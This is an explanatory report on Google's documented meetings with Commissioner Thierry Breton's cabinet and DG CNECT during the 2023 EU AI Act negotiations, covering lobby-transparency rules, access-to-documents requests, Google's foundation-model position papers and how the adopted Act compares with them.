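# Google's meetings with Thierry Breton's cabinet and DG CNECT during the EU AI Act negotiations of 2023

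## How the AI Act was negotiated and how lobby meetings were recorded

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, each amended the proposal, and the two agreed on a final text in December 2023. The main dispute in the final year of negotiations was over rules for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by developers to many uses. Google, which builds such models, met during the negotiations with Thierry Breton, the Commissioner responsible for the law, as well as with his advisers and the head of the department that had drafted it. Outsiders' knowledge of those meetings depends on what the Commission published at the time, what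 its officials wrote down, and what it later released on request.

### The dispute over foundation models

The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. It would have banned some applications, imposed stricter rules on risky ones and left most AI with few rules or none, according to *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying and campaigns against it. General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because one model can help write a birthday poem and also rank job applicants, and the company that trains it is usually not the one that does the ranking. Either the model's developer carries some of the legal duties, or all of them fall on the business that builds an application with it.

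OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, just as the Council was finishing its position. The Council proposed extending some requirements for high-risk systems to "general-purpose AI systems", but left the difficult details for the Commission to work out later. Parliament was still drafting its position in March 2023, when the two members leading its work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing as high-risk any system that could produce complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that this would cover many activities that carry no risk at all. Parliament settled on a tiered scheme that gave foundation models their own duties without classing them as high-risk by default.

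Parliament adopted that position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, a legal commentary from before the vote, called the duties on providers of these models perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

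A new Article 28b set out those duties. A provider would have had to show the authorities how it dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of generative models, the kind behind ChatGPT, would also have had to disclose that content was machine-generated, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The European Parliament's amendments also offered a simpler way to comply, because a model that met published European technical standards would count as meeting Article 28b as far as those standards covered the article's requirements.

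Few people outside Parliament were satisfied with this. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, said the text covered foundation models only "to a limited extent". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, but later withdrew the threat.

### The trilogues

Parliament and Council must adopt the same text before it becomes law. They can exchange drafts through formal readings, but their negotiators usually meet in private with the Commission, in meetings called trilogues, and agree on wording that both institutions then approve.

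The working document is a long table with four columns, which set out the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version, the Council's version and the draft agreement, article by article. In an annex to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 24 November 2023 to the member states' ambassadors, green rows mark wording ready for confirmation and red rows mark points that still needed a political decision. The same note describes the first four rounds. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) confirms their dates and adds the fifth.

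| Round | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 June 2023 | Institutions set out priorities, straight after Parliament's vote; broad mandate for technical staff |
| 2 | 18 July 2023 | Agreement on less controversial parts and most of the chapter on support for innovation |
| 3 | 2–3 October 2023 | More of the less controversial parts; no deal on high-risk classification or on the law's scope |
| 4 | 24 October 2023 | Agreement on how to classify systems as high-risk; foundation models discussed without result |
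| 5 | 6–8 December 2023 | Agreement on all remaining political issues |

Calendars from the summer of 2023 can give the wrong dates for the October rounds. CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, listed them for 3 and 26 October, as then planned.

Much of the drafting happened between the rounds. In the month after 24 October, the negotiators held six technical meetings and had what the November note calls "numerous informal contacts". Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, consulted the other governments on compromise wording from 9 to 23 November, and the ambassadors revised its negotiating mandate on 29 November and 1 December. Anyone who wanted to change the law's wording had reason to be in touch during those weeks, so a lobby meeting could be well timed without falling near one of the five dates.

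Foundation models were still unresolved when the last round of negotiations began. During the autumn, France, Germany and Italy had reportedly opposed any regulation of them, and Parliament's negotiators had walked out of the talks, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warned that without a deal soon the law would probably have to wait until after the European elections of June 2024, a delay of at least a year. Negotiators still had no agreement after 22 hours of talks on 7 December, but they reached one the next day.

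### Breton, the cabinet and DG CNECT

Breton, the Commissioner for the Internal Market, took part in the final trilogue in person; a photograph with the report by Baccini (2023) shows him there on 7 December. A Commissioner is a politician nominated by a national government, and works through two groups of staff. The cabinet is a small personal office of political advisers who brief the Commissioner, follow the most important files and pass political instructions to the civil service. DG CNECT, the department for digital policy, employs the permanent officials who drafted the AI Act. Its Director-General in 2023 was Roberto Viola, with directors and heads of unit below him.

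In a trilogue, Parliament and Council decide, while the Commission formally acts as a neutral mediator but can have some influence over the result by supplying wording. During the AI Act talks, it offered a "compromise proposal" on high-risk systems, with conditions under which a company could judge for itself that its system posed no significant risk. The negotiators accepted the principle in late October, after some changes and despite criticism from Parliament's own legal service. Although this episode concerned high-risk systems rather than foundation models, it explains why a company would seek out the Commission at a stage when the Commission formally no longer had a vote.

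### What the public could see in 2023

The EU's Transparency Register is a public database of organisations that try to influence EU law and policy. The European Commission says it shows what interests they pursue and with what budgets. Commissioners, members of their cabinets and Directors-General could meet lobbyists only if they were registered, and since 2014 had also been required to publish those meetings. This duty covered around 400 people, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*.

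A published entry gave the date and place of the meeting, the Commission participants, the name of the organisation and the subject. An entry can show that Google met a member of Breton's cabinet on a certain day to discuss artificial intelligence, but not what the company asked for or what answer it got. It also does not show who attended for Google, because the Commission does not publish the names of organisations' representatives.

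DG CNECT officials below the Director-General, including the directors and heads of unit who run the teams that draft legislation, did not have to publish their meetings with companies. Letters, emails and position papers were not listed publicly either, whoever received them. A count of published meetings from 2023 therefore gives only a minimum number of contacts.

It is hard to say how far the published count falls below the true figure, but later data give some idea. After the Commission extended the duty to publish meetings to about 1,100 more officials, *New data, more corporate access* (Kergueno, 2025) counted 5,813 lobby meetings in roughly the first four months of the new Commission, against 2,183 in a similar period of the previous one. Kergueno works for Transparency International EU, which had campaigned for the change. The comparison is rough because the count treats a meeting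 with several organisations as several meetings, and because the earlier period, if it also ran from the start of a mandate, included the first weeks of the pandemic in 2020. Even so, the gap suggests that much lobbying took place at levels of the Commission that published no meetings in 2023.

### Asking for more, and case 204/2024/MIG

Anyone who wants to know what was said at a meeting has to request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access. The Commission searches its files and releases what it finds, often with passages blacked out to protect personal data or business interests. A dissatisfied applicant can ask the Commission to reconsider by filing a confirmatory application, and after that can go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. Applicants cannot use the regulation to obtain the notes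 that Members of the European Parliament take at lobby meetings.

The procedure works only if someone made a written record. In August 2023 a journalist filed eight requests about 58 meetings between the Commission and lobbyists. For 38 of these, the Commission pointed to earlier requests or to documents already released. After two searches, it found minutes for seven of the remaining 20 meetings and no documents at all for eight.

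The journalist complained in January 2024 that the Commission was failing to keep proper records. The complaint relied on a note of 27 January 2021, in which the Commission's Secretary-General told heads of cabinet that good administration meant drafting concise minutes of lobby meetings, with the main points raised and any conclusions. The Commission told the Ombudsman in writing that it had no legal duty to take minutes, and called the note "an internal recommendation". It also cited a 2007 judgment, *WWF European Policy Programme v Council*. In that case, the court held that institutions must document their activities as far as possible and in a predictable way, but that the Council had not broken the access law by failing to produce minutes on one item of a meeting.

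The same answer contained a correction: while preparing it, the Commission had found minutes of three more meetings, which two searches had missed. One was a meeting on 21 March 2023 between the European carmakers' association and Breton, the Commissioner for the Internal Market, together with a member of his cabinet. Google was visiting the same office that year. A reply from the Commission that it holds no minutes of a meeting is therefore fairly weak evidence that none exist.

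The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's record keeping* closed the case on 20 November 2024, concluding that no further inquiries were justified. By then the dispute had narrowed to 15 meetings. Two had never taken place, six had minutes, and seven had none. The Commission said that, for those seven, either the preparatory papers already covered the content well enough or the lobbyists had merely presented positions that other documents contained. The Ombudsman found these explanations credible. The journalist had not answered two invitations to comment.

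This result is milder for the Commission than the complaint had invited, but it leaves much unsettled. Officials write a briefing before a meeting based on what they expect to hear, so it cannot show whether a visitor raised something else or how the Commissioner replied. The Commission also claimed that its services followed the recommendation on minutes in the overwhelming majority of cases, but it based this on a "cursory inspection" of files on more than 100 meetings and counted documents of all kinds, not just minutes. The decision also did not resolve a disagreement over the 2021 note, which the European Ombudsman took to mean that Commissioners and their cabinets "are required to keep meaningful records" and the Commission maintained was not binding on anyone.

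The Commission was also slow to respond. The journalist asked in August 2023, and the Commission's decisions on the second round of requests arrived between 8 December 2023 and 17 January 2024. The disputed meetings the Commission named were with carmakers, mining and environmental groups, and others, and had no evident link to AI. But a request about the AI Act on the same timetable would have received its final answer on or after the day the last trilogue ended.

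### The rules since December 2024

On 4 December 2024 the Commission adopted two decisions that close several of these gaps for later laws. Since 1 January 2025, they have extended the duty to publish to all staff in management posts, which the EU Transparency Register's *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024) lists as Directors-General, directors and heads of unit. Minutes are now compulsory. According to the European Commission's *Data Protection Notice* on the subject, they must cover the main points raised, the positions expressed and any conclusions, and they appear on the website of the Commissioner or department concerned.

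The rules still do not cover officials below head of unit or the names of individual lobbyists. The European Commission defended leaving out lobbyists' names in a dispute over a June 2024 meeting with the Tony Blair Institute, where it had released the name of a cabinet member but withheld those of the institute's staff. The Ombudsman suggested that the Commission could ask lobbyists whether they agreed to be named, but the Commission replied that this was incompatible with its new rules. The decisions also do not apply to meetings held in 2023, so the available sources for the AI Act negotiations are still the short entries and the access requests.

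Public access to correspondence also still depends on formal requests. In January 2026 The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* described a year-long effort to obtain letters from Meta, Google and Amazon to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner who now oversees the EU's digital rules. Viola, still the top official in the department, refused in May 2025, saying release could "undermine their commercial interests". The newspaper appealed, and the Commission gave way. A spokesman said the Commission upheld the highest standards of transparency and released documents in nearly 80 per cent of cases.

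The letters were fairly ordinary. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote that the company was "deeply committed" to Europe, mentioned its investment of more than €4.5 billion in a data centre in Virkkunen's native Finland, and asked to discuss how two EU laws on online platforms were working.

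## Google's recorded meetings with Breton, the cabinet and DG CNECT

Google met Breton, his advisers or Roberto Viola, the head of DG CNECT, at least three times in 2023. One meeting took place three weeks before the trilogues began, and the other two during them. Most of the evidence comes from AsktheEU.org, a website that sends people's access requests to EU institutions and publishes the correspondence.

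| Date | Commission participants | For Google | Subject | Files released | Stage of the trilogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2023 | Breton, Maurits-Jan Prinz, Eleonora Ocello | Sundar Pichai | AI Pact, EU rules and election disinformation, by Breton's account | Briefing, back-to-office report, Google's email and a letter of 5 June | Three weeks before the first round |
| 26 June 2023 | Viola | Not named | Not stated in the access request | None as of March 2026 | Twelve days after the first round |
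| 4 October 2023 | Prinz, Ocello | Not named | AI Act and Digital Services Act, by the title of the released note | Back-to-office report | The day after the third round |

Google held at least three meetings. They can be traced because journalists and campaigners asked for documents about them, and there may be others that nobody asked about. The Commission also did not have to publish any meetings Google held with officials below Viola's rank.

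### Sundar Pichai's visit on 24 May

Reuters' *Alphabet CEO to meet EU industry chief Breton, EU deputy chief* reported on 12 May that Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, would meet Breton and Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, later that month. PYMNTS reported that Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, met Pichai the same day as Breton and posted about it on Twitter. Prinz and Ocello, two members of Breton's cabinet, joined his meeting with Pichai, according to *Google meeting 2023-05-24*, Lisanne van Vucht's access request for the investigative news outlet Follow the Money.

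The European Commission's *Thierry Breton's team* lists Prinz's responsibilities as including artificial intelligence, technical standards and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating technology policy. Ocello handled disinformation, copyright, the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms may treat competitors and business users. Some of these responsibilities overlapped with the dispute over foundation models, since Parliament's draft relied on technical standards and required a summary of copyrighted training material. But Google had business with Breton's office under all of these laws, so the presence of these two advisers is weak evidence of what was discussed.

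### The AI Pact

After the meeting, Breton announced plans for an "AI Pact", a set of voluntary commitments by AI developers. He said in a statement that "we cannot afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable", and that Pichai agreed. Liboreiro (2023) explained in *'We can't afford to wait'* that companies would have a grace period even after the law was adopted, and that it could take up to three years to apply in full. The Pact would cover that period and include "all major" AI companies, European or not.

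Breton told a parliamentary committee later that day that the interim rules would follow the "broad outlines" of the AI Act and might include labels on AI systems. He also said that "we must not slow down innovation", but insisted on being firm about certain elements that would need supervision.

It is less clear what Google had promised. Liboreiro wrote that the Commission and Google had "committed to crafting" the Pact. MLex's *Google asked to help with ‘AI pact’ by EU digital chief* (2023), a summary of Breton's official statement, records only that Breton had asked Pichai to help form one. According to the summary, Pichai had also committed to complying with all EU rules, and the two had discussed online misinformation around European elections. All of this is Breton's version. Google did not immediately answer Liboreiro's request for comment.

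The Commission was already discussing interim rules before Pichai arrived. On 23 May, Vestager had said that the EU and the United States would work more closely on minimum standards for AI before legislation took effect, VOA reported. In her post about meeting Pichai, she called for a voluntary agreement on "universal rules" and mentioned that G7 digital ministers had already discussed the matter. A week later, Breton argued for "global rules" on AI at the Trade and Technology Council in Luleå, Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council, Thierry Breton stresses importance of global rules* (2023). Vestager's international agreement and Breton's Pact were separate projects, but both were meant to cover the period before legislation took effect. The Pact therefore looks more like a Commission initiative that Google was willing to support than a concession to Google,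 although the public statements do not rule out earlier contacts about it.

The Pact offered Google a part in working out what companies would commit to before the AI Act applied, based on a text still under negotiation. It did not change the Act, and Parliament and Council still had to decide what the law would require.

Press reports from that day differ on how far the negotiations had got. Liboreiro described legislators as "currently negotiating" the Act, and MLex placed it in its "final negotiations". VOA correctly reported that Parliament and the member states had yet to start negotiating with each other. Foo (2023), in *EU, Google to develop voluntary AI pact ahead of new AI rules*, and VOA both reported that Breton was urging the two sides to finish before the end of the year. Google therefore met Breton before the trilogues began and before the Commission took up its role as mediator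 in them.

### The documents from the May meeting

DG CNECT released four documents about the meeting:

- a briefing for the meeting;
- a back-to-office report, which is an official's short internal note of what was said;
- an email from Google dated 5 June 2023;
- a letter of the same date, which the file name describes as an attachment.

The back-to-office report is the document most likely to contain both sides of the conversation, since officials wrote the briefing before the meeting and the email would give only Google's side. None of the four titles mentions AI, the AI Act or foundation models. The titles show that a record of the meeting exists and that Google wrote afterwards, but not what the company asked for.

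The email and letter came twelve days after the meeting and nine days before Parliament's vote and the first trilogue. The timing suggests that Google may have wanted to influence the opening of the talks, but the company could also have written to thank Breton for the meeting, or to follow up on elections or the platform laws.

At least three people requested these documents. Maximilian Henning (2023) filed his request, *Documents related to 24.05.2023 meeting with Google*, on 16 June 2023, when the trilogues were just starting. DG CNECT had until 7 July to answer, extended the deadline to 28 July, and missed the new deadline. At least two of the five trilogue rounds were over by the time Henning received the files, but this was still early enough for them to inform public debate in the autumn, when the dispute over foundation models was at its height.

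Edith Hancock of the news outlet POLITICO signed *Breton and Google* (Gennet, 2023), a request dated 3 July 2023. Like Henning, she wrote to DG GROW, the Commission's industry department, which also worked for Breton. DG GROW passed the case to DG CNECT as the department responsible for "digital matters". DG CNECT's digital responsibilities were much wider than the AI Act, so the transfer does not show that the meeting was mainly about the Act.

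Van Vucht asked again on 26 November 2024, and DG CNECT sent files with the same four document titles some time after 20 January 2025. AsktheEU.org lists Henning's request as "successful" and van Vucht's as "partially successful". Requesters are asked to classify the replies on the website themselves, so the difference does not necessarily mean that the Commission withheld more the second time. Each release included a list showing the "type of disclosure" for the documents identified, which is a better guide to what the Commission held back.

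### Roberto Viola's meeting on 26 June

Much less is known about Google's meeting with Viola. It took place twelve days after the first trilogue and about three weeks before the second. Viola was the top official in the department that had drafted the AI Act, so it would have been natural for Google to see him about the Act's technical details. But the department also worked on the Digital Services Act and other digital laws, and the available evidence does not show which laws they discussed.

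On 19 December 2024, Felix Duffy of LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for lobbying transparency, requested all documents about the meeting. An answer to the request, titled *2023-06-26 Meeting with Google*, was due by 22 January 2025. After Duffy sent a reminder, DG CNECT apologised and wrote, "Please be assured that the reply is about to come." In March 2026, AsktheEU.org still listed the response as "long overdue".

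DG CNECT missed the deadline, but its long silence does not show that it had something to hide, or even that it had any record of the meeting. The reply may also have gone astray. DG CNECT's apology covered several of Duffy's requests together, and the Commission has misdirected a joint reply before. A request about two members of Jourová's cabinet appeared to have gone unanswered until van Vucht complained (van Vucht, 2024, *2023-09-28 Google Meeting*). The Commission then explained that it had sent one reply for two cases, but only to the email address for the other case, *Meeting Google 2023-10-05* (van Vucht, 2024).

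Duffy had more success with another request. The Commission released at least some documents about a meeting that Jourová's cabinet held with Google on 27 June, the day after Viola's, according to Duffy's *2023-06-27 Cabinet member of Věra Jourová meeting with Google*.

### The cabinet meeting on 4 October

According to van Vucht in *2023-10-04 Google Meeting*, Prinz and Ocello met Google again on 4 October 2023, this time without Breton. The third trilogue had ended the day before, and the negotiators discussed foundation models at the next one, less than three weeks after the meeting.

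This meeting is the clearest link between Google, Breton's cabinet and the AI Act during the trilogues. DG CNECT released an internal back-to-office report whose title describes the two advisers as "meeting Google on the EU AI Act and the DSA" (Digital Services Act), so there is little doubt that the AI Act was on the agenda. For the May meeting, the link to AI comes from Breton's public statements.

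The title does not mention foundation models, and Google could have raised any part of the AI Act, including the high-risk rules that had just held up the trilogue. The title also does not show how the advisers responded or how much of the meeting was about the Digital Services Act. The participants' roles match both subjects, since Prinz was responsible for AI and Ocello for the platform laws.

Follow the Money filed its request on 18 December 2024, more than a year after the negotiators had reached their deal. DG CNECT extended its deadline to 11 February 2025, missed it, and later sent the report with a list of the documents it had identified. Its delay added only weeks or months to the year that had passed before the request. Unlike the May release, this one contained no briefing and no letter from Google. Such papers may not have existed, or DG CNECT may have withheld them.

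None of the three traced meetings took place in the nine weeks between 4 October and 8 December, the day Breton announced the political agreement in *The European AI Act is here!* (Breton, 2023). Much of the bargaining over foundation models happened in those weeks. The available list is too incomplete to rule out contact between Google and these offices then, but anyone who argues that Google influenced the final compromise through Breton's office needs other evidence for that period.

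### Meetings with other Commissioners

Google also had frequent contact with other parts of the Commission that autumn, so a total for the whole institution includes meetings that did not involve Breton's office. Besides the meetings of 28 September and 5 October that van Vucht asked about, Jourová or members of her cabinet met the company on 26 September (Duffy 2024, *2023-09-26 Meeting with Google*), 25 October (Schenk, *2023-10-25 Meeting with Google and Jourová*) and 4 December (Schenk, *2023-12-04 Meeting with Google*). The last of these took place two days before the final trilogue began.

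Energy Commissioner Kadri Simson met Google on 9 October (Schenk, *2023-10-09 Meeting with Google*). Justice Commissioner Didier Reynders met Kent Walker on 28 November. The reply to Schenk in *2023-11-28 Meeting with Google* came from a digital platforms unit in the competition department, which suggests that the meeting had more to do with competition cases than with the AI Act.

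## What Google asked for on foundation models and what the law says

Google set out its position on foundation models in papers it sent to member states' governments in September and October 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the papers from the Swedish government through access requests and published them. The papers do not show what Google's lobbyists told Breton's cabinet on 4 October.

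### The September and October papers

In early September Google wrote that the law should focus "only on the most capable foundation models", and only when businesses deployed them for high-risk uses, which include ranking job applicants. Parliament's draft Article 28b had neither limit.

Google also objected to three other duties, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. It called disclosing copyrighted training material "unnecessary and difficult to implement" and opposed reporting on environmental impact. It wanted transparency duties, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, to apply only to deep fakes (realistic but false images, recordings or videos). That would have exempted most of what a chatbot writes.

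By mid-October the negotiators were discussing a new plan, which Spain described to the other governments in a note of 17 October, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by an industry association and three AI companies, summarised the plan as three tiers. All foundation models would have some transparency duties, "very capable" ones would have more, and the remaining tier was for general-purpose AI systems "used at scale".

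Google responded with *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). In the paper, Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for systems "at scale", whereas Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google wanted them to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. The group's quotation differs slightly from the paper's wording, so it may come from a covering email or another version. For the most advanced models, Google proposed that the Commission write a code of practice with industry and AI experts. If legislators insisted on an additional tier, Google wanted them to define it by what models could do. Which tier Google opposed matters because the adopted law has a tier for advanced models and none for systems at scale.

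### The argument for regulating uses

Google's central argument was that the danger of a general-purpose system depends on how people use it. A mistake in summarising a football report does little harm, but the same model could do serious harm if it made a mistake in summarising a patient's records. The business that builds the medical tool knows who will rely on it, what harm an error could do and whether a doctor will check the result. The model's developer may supply thousands of businesses and cannot foresee every use. If the law puts the duties on the developer, the developer has to prepare for the riskiest uses, which raises costs for the harmless ones too.

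The Commission's 2021 proposal followed the same logic, so Google could present itself as defending the law's original design. Google called the tiers a "radical departure" from that approach. Germany, France and Italy (2023) made a similar argument in a joint paper in November.

The main difficulty is that a business often cannot correct faults in a model it did not train. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* that biased training data makes discriminatory results more likely whatever the application's developer does. Teichmann (2026) used legal principles including control and foreseeability to reach a similar conclusion, that those who design and train foundation models should bear duties of transparency and safety. The hospital knows how it will use the medical tool, but only the model's developer knows what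 went into the model and can retrain it. This is a good reason to divide the duties between them rather than exempt either.

Google's October paper partly conceded this point. Arguing against counting users, Google wrote that "it is the a priori presence of harmful capabilities that drive risks". A model has such capabilities before anyone deploys it. Google also accepted that the Act should leave room for risks not tied to a particular use. Its remaining disagreement with Parliament was over how the law should identify dangerous models and how much it should leave to voluntary codes.

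### Thresholds and outside testing

The plan's critics expected regulators to identify the most capable models partly by the computing power used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. Google argued that computing power, the number of users and the amount of training data do not measure risk. "Think of crash tests for cars instead of assessing details of their production," it wrote. Google used the comparison to object to thresholds based on these measures, not to argue that advanced models needed no scrutiny.

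Google gave the example of two models trained with the same amount of computing power, measured in FLOPs. They are not equally safe, because only one developer checks its data for bias and tests its model continuously. Google also pointed to small models that performed surprisingly well, such as Mistral 7B, and to models trained to imitate larger ones. Its example of a technique called LoRA was weaker, because LoRA mainly reduces the computing resources needed to adapt an existing model, not to train one from scratch.

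User numbers had different problems, because nobody knows them before release and one model may be built into many companies' products. A system used by a few decision-makers in a critical sector could also do more damage than one that millions use for trivial tasks.

These are good reasons not to treat computing power as a measure of harm, but legislators also need a way to decide which developers must comply. Developers can estimate computing power before training ends, while Google conceded that suitable performance tests were "not commonly established or defined". It also conceded that, other things being equal, more computing power tended to go with greater capability. Waiting for better tests would have left the law without a workable threshold for some time.

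Google supported internal red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, but opposed a general duty to let external teams do it. It argued that there were too few qualified testers and no agreed standards, and that the same tester might see several competitors' secrets. It suggested that companies disclose their testing methods but not the results.

### The rules for general-purpose models

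Negotiators settled the rules for foundation models before they suspended the final trilogue on 7 December. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", despite pressure from the three governments to use codes of conduct instead. The adopted text calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Its definition, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

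The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and give businesses building on the model enough information to understand its limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

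Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. *Article 51* presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOPs). A provider can argue that its model does not pose this risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

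Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* explains that providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but those that don't must demonstrate another adequate method.

### Google's requests compared with the Act

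The table covers both papers. A match does not show that Google caused the result, since other companies and governments made some of the same requests.

| Google's request | Adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the most capable models | Basic duties for nearly all general-purpose models, with heavier ones for those posing systemic risk | Partly met |
| Apply the rules only to high-risk uses | Model duties apply whatever the use | Refused |
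| Reject the tier for systems "at scale" | No such tier | Met |
| Use performance tests instead of size thresholds | Capability is the legal test, but computing power creates a presumption and user numbers can count | Partly met |
| Leave the details for advanced models to a code of practice | A code fills in the details of binding duties | Partly met |
| No general duty of external testing | Providers must test, but Article 55 does not require outside testers | Met |
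| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Refused |
| No environmental reporting | Energy consumption recorded in documentation for the AI Office | Partly met |
| Limit transparency duties to deep fakes | Duties also cover chatbots and some AI-generated text | Refused |
| Keep labels and watermarks voluntary | Machine-readable marking is compulsory | Refused |

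The Act partly supports Google's argument about computing power. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, for reasons that include better algorithms and more efficient hardware, the same advances Google had warned would make a fixed number unreliable. The Act still uses a number, but treats it as a presumption.

Under the Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can require access to it, for example when a provider's documents are not enough to show whether it complies. This is fairly close to what Google wanted, which was for access to its systems to remain a last resort. Providers give their documentation to the authorities on request, and the Act protects trade secrets.

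On copyright, Parliament's draft required a summary only of training data "protected under copyright law", as Inside Privacy noted, but the final Act requires a summary of all training content. Providers therefore do not have to work out which works are protected, which may address part of Google's complaint about difficulty. Wolters Kluwer's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* called the summary a "relatively light requirement", but expected it to show whether developers had used lawfully accessible sources.

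Google did better on the environment. Early accounts of the December deal, such as Social Europe's *The AI Act*, described a duty on providers of systemic-risk models to report on energy efficiency. In the final text, Annex XI requires a model's technical documentation to include its known or estimated energy consumption. This applies to general-purpose models more widely, but the figure is not public, and the annex does not cover water use or other environmental effects.

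The transparency rules in Article 50 cover more than deep fakes. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible. Businesses and others using AI must label deep fakes. The duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU*). Those using AI must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

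### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market by that date in 2025 into compliance. The Commission alone enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of annual turnover, under the timetable in Stephenson Harwood's *EU* (2024).

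In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and Council reached a deal on 6 May 2026. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expected formal adoption over the summer. The deal did not change the compute threshold or the duties of model providers. Industry had asked for more time to comply with Article 53, but the negotiators refused, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

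The deal did affect transparency. Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reported a grace period until 2 December for measures on AI-generated content. Both dates have passed. The deal also clarified how the AI Office and national authorities divide supervision. Google had warned in October 2023 that splitting enforcement between them could lead to inconsistent decisions.

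Google has since joined the codes of practice that accompany these rules. In July 2025 it said it would sign the code for general-purpose models, which Meta had rejected (Gulf Today, *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta*, 2025). A year later, Massin (2026), who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that the company would also sign the code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Massin pointed to Google's own watermarking tool, SynthID. Companies can decline to sign, but they must then show the authorities that their own measures meet the Act's requirements, according to PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code as advertisers face 3% turnover fines*.

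## What Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded

Corporate Europe Observatory published *Byte by byte* in November 2023, three weeks before the final deal on the AI Act. It argued that large technology companies had used their access to senior officials to weaken the rules on foundation models. LobbyControl agreed and added research on Germany. *Byte by byte* ends by comparing technology companies to the tobacco industry, but readers can check part of its argument against the company papers that Corporate Europe Observatory released.

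Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* had made a similar case in February 2023. It said that direct pressure, covert groups, industry-funded experts and a late push by the US government had already reduced the safety duties in the draft law. Parliament and Council had also both put off the question of general-purpose AI, which the paper counted as a success for the companies. That success was short-lived, since Parliament adopted duties for foundation models in June.

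### How the group counted meetings

By the group's count, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten, the most of any organisation and only two fewer than all civil society groups combined.

Google's ten meetings were with European Commissioners and their cabinets, not only Breton's. Only two of the traced meetings, those of 24 May and 4 October, involved Breton or his advisers. Viola was neither a Commissioner nor a cabinet member, so his June meeting should fall outside the ten. One trip could also account for several meetings. Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, wrote in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, published by Social Europe, that Pichai met three Commissioners in one day.

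Corporate Europe Observatory explained its method in detail only for the European Parliament. Parltrack, a project that collects parliamentary data, gathered 51,846 published meetings on 12 October 2023, 12,924 of them held that year. Corporate Europe Observatory counted a meeting as about AI if its title or a related field mentioned the subject in any language. That left 277 meetings, two-thirds of them with industry.

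The study gives no cut-off date for the Commission data. The count cannot run past the study's publication on 17 November, so it misses at least the last three weeks of talks. It also depends on the subject officials entered for each meeting. A meeting recorded as "digital policy" could be left out even if it was mostly about AI, while one recorded under AI and two other laws would count in full.

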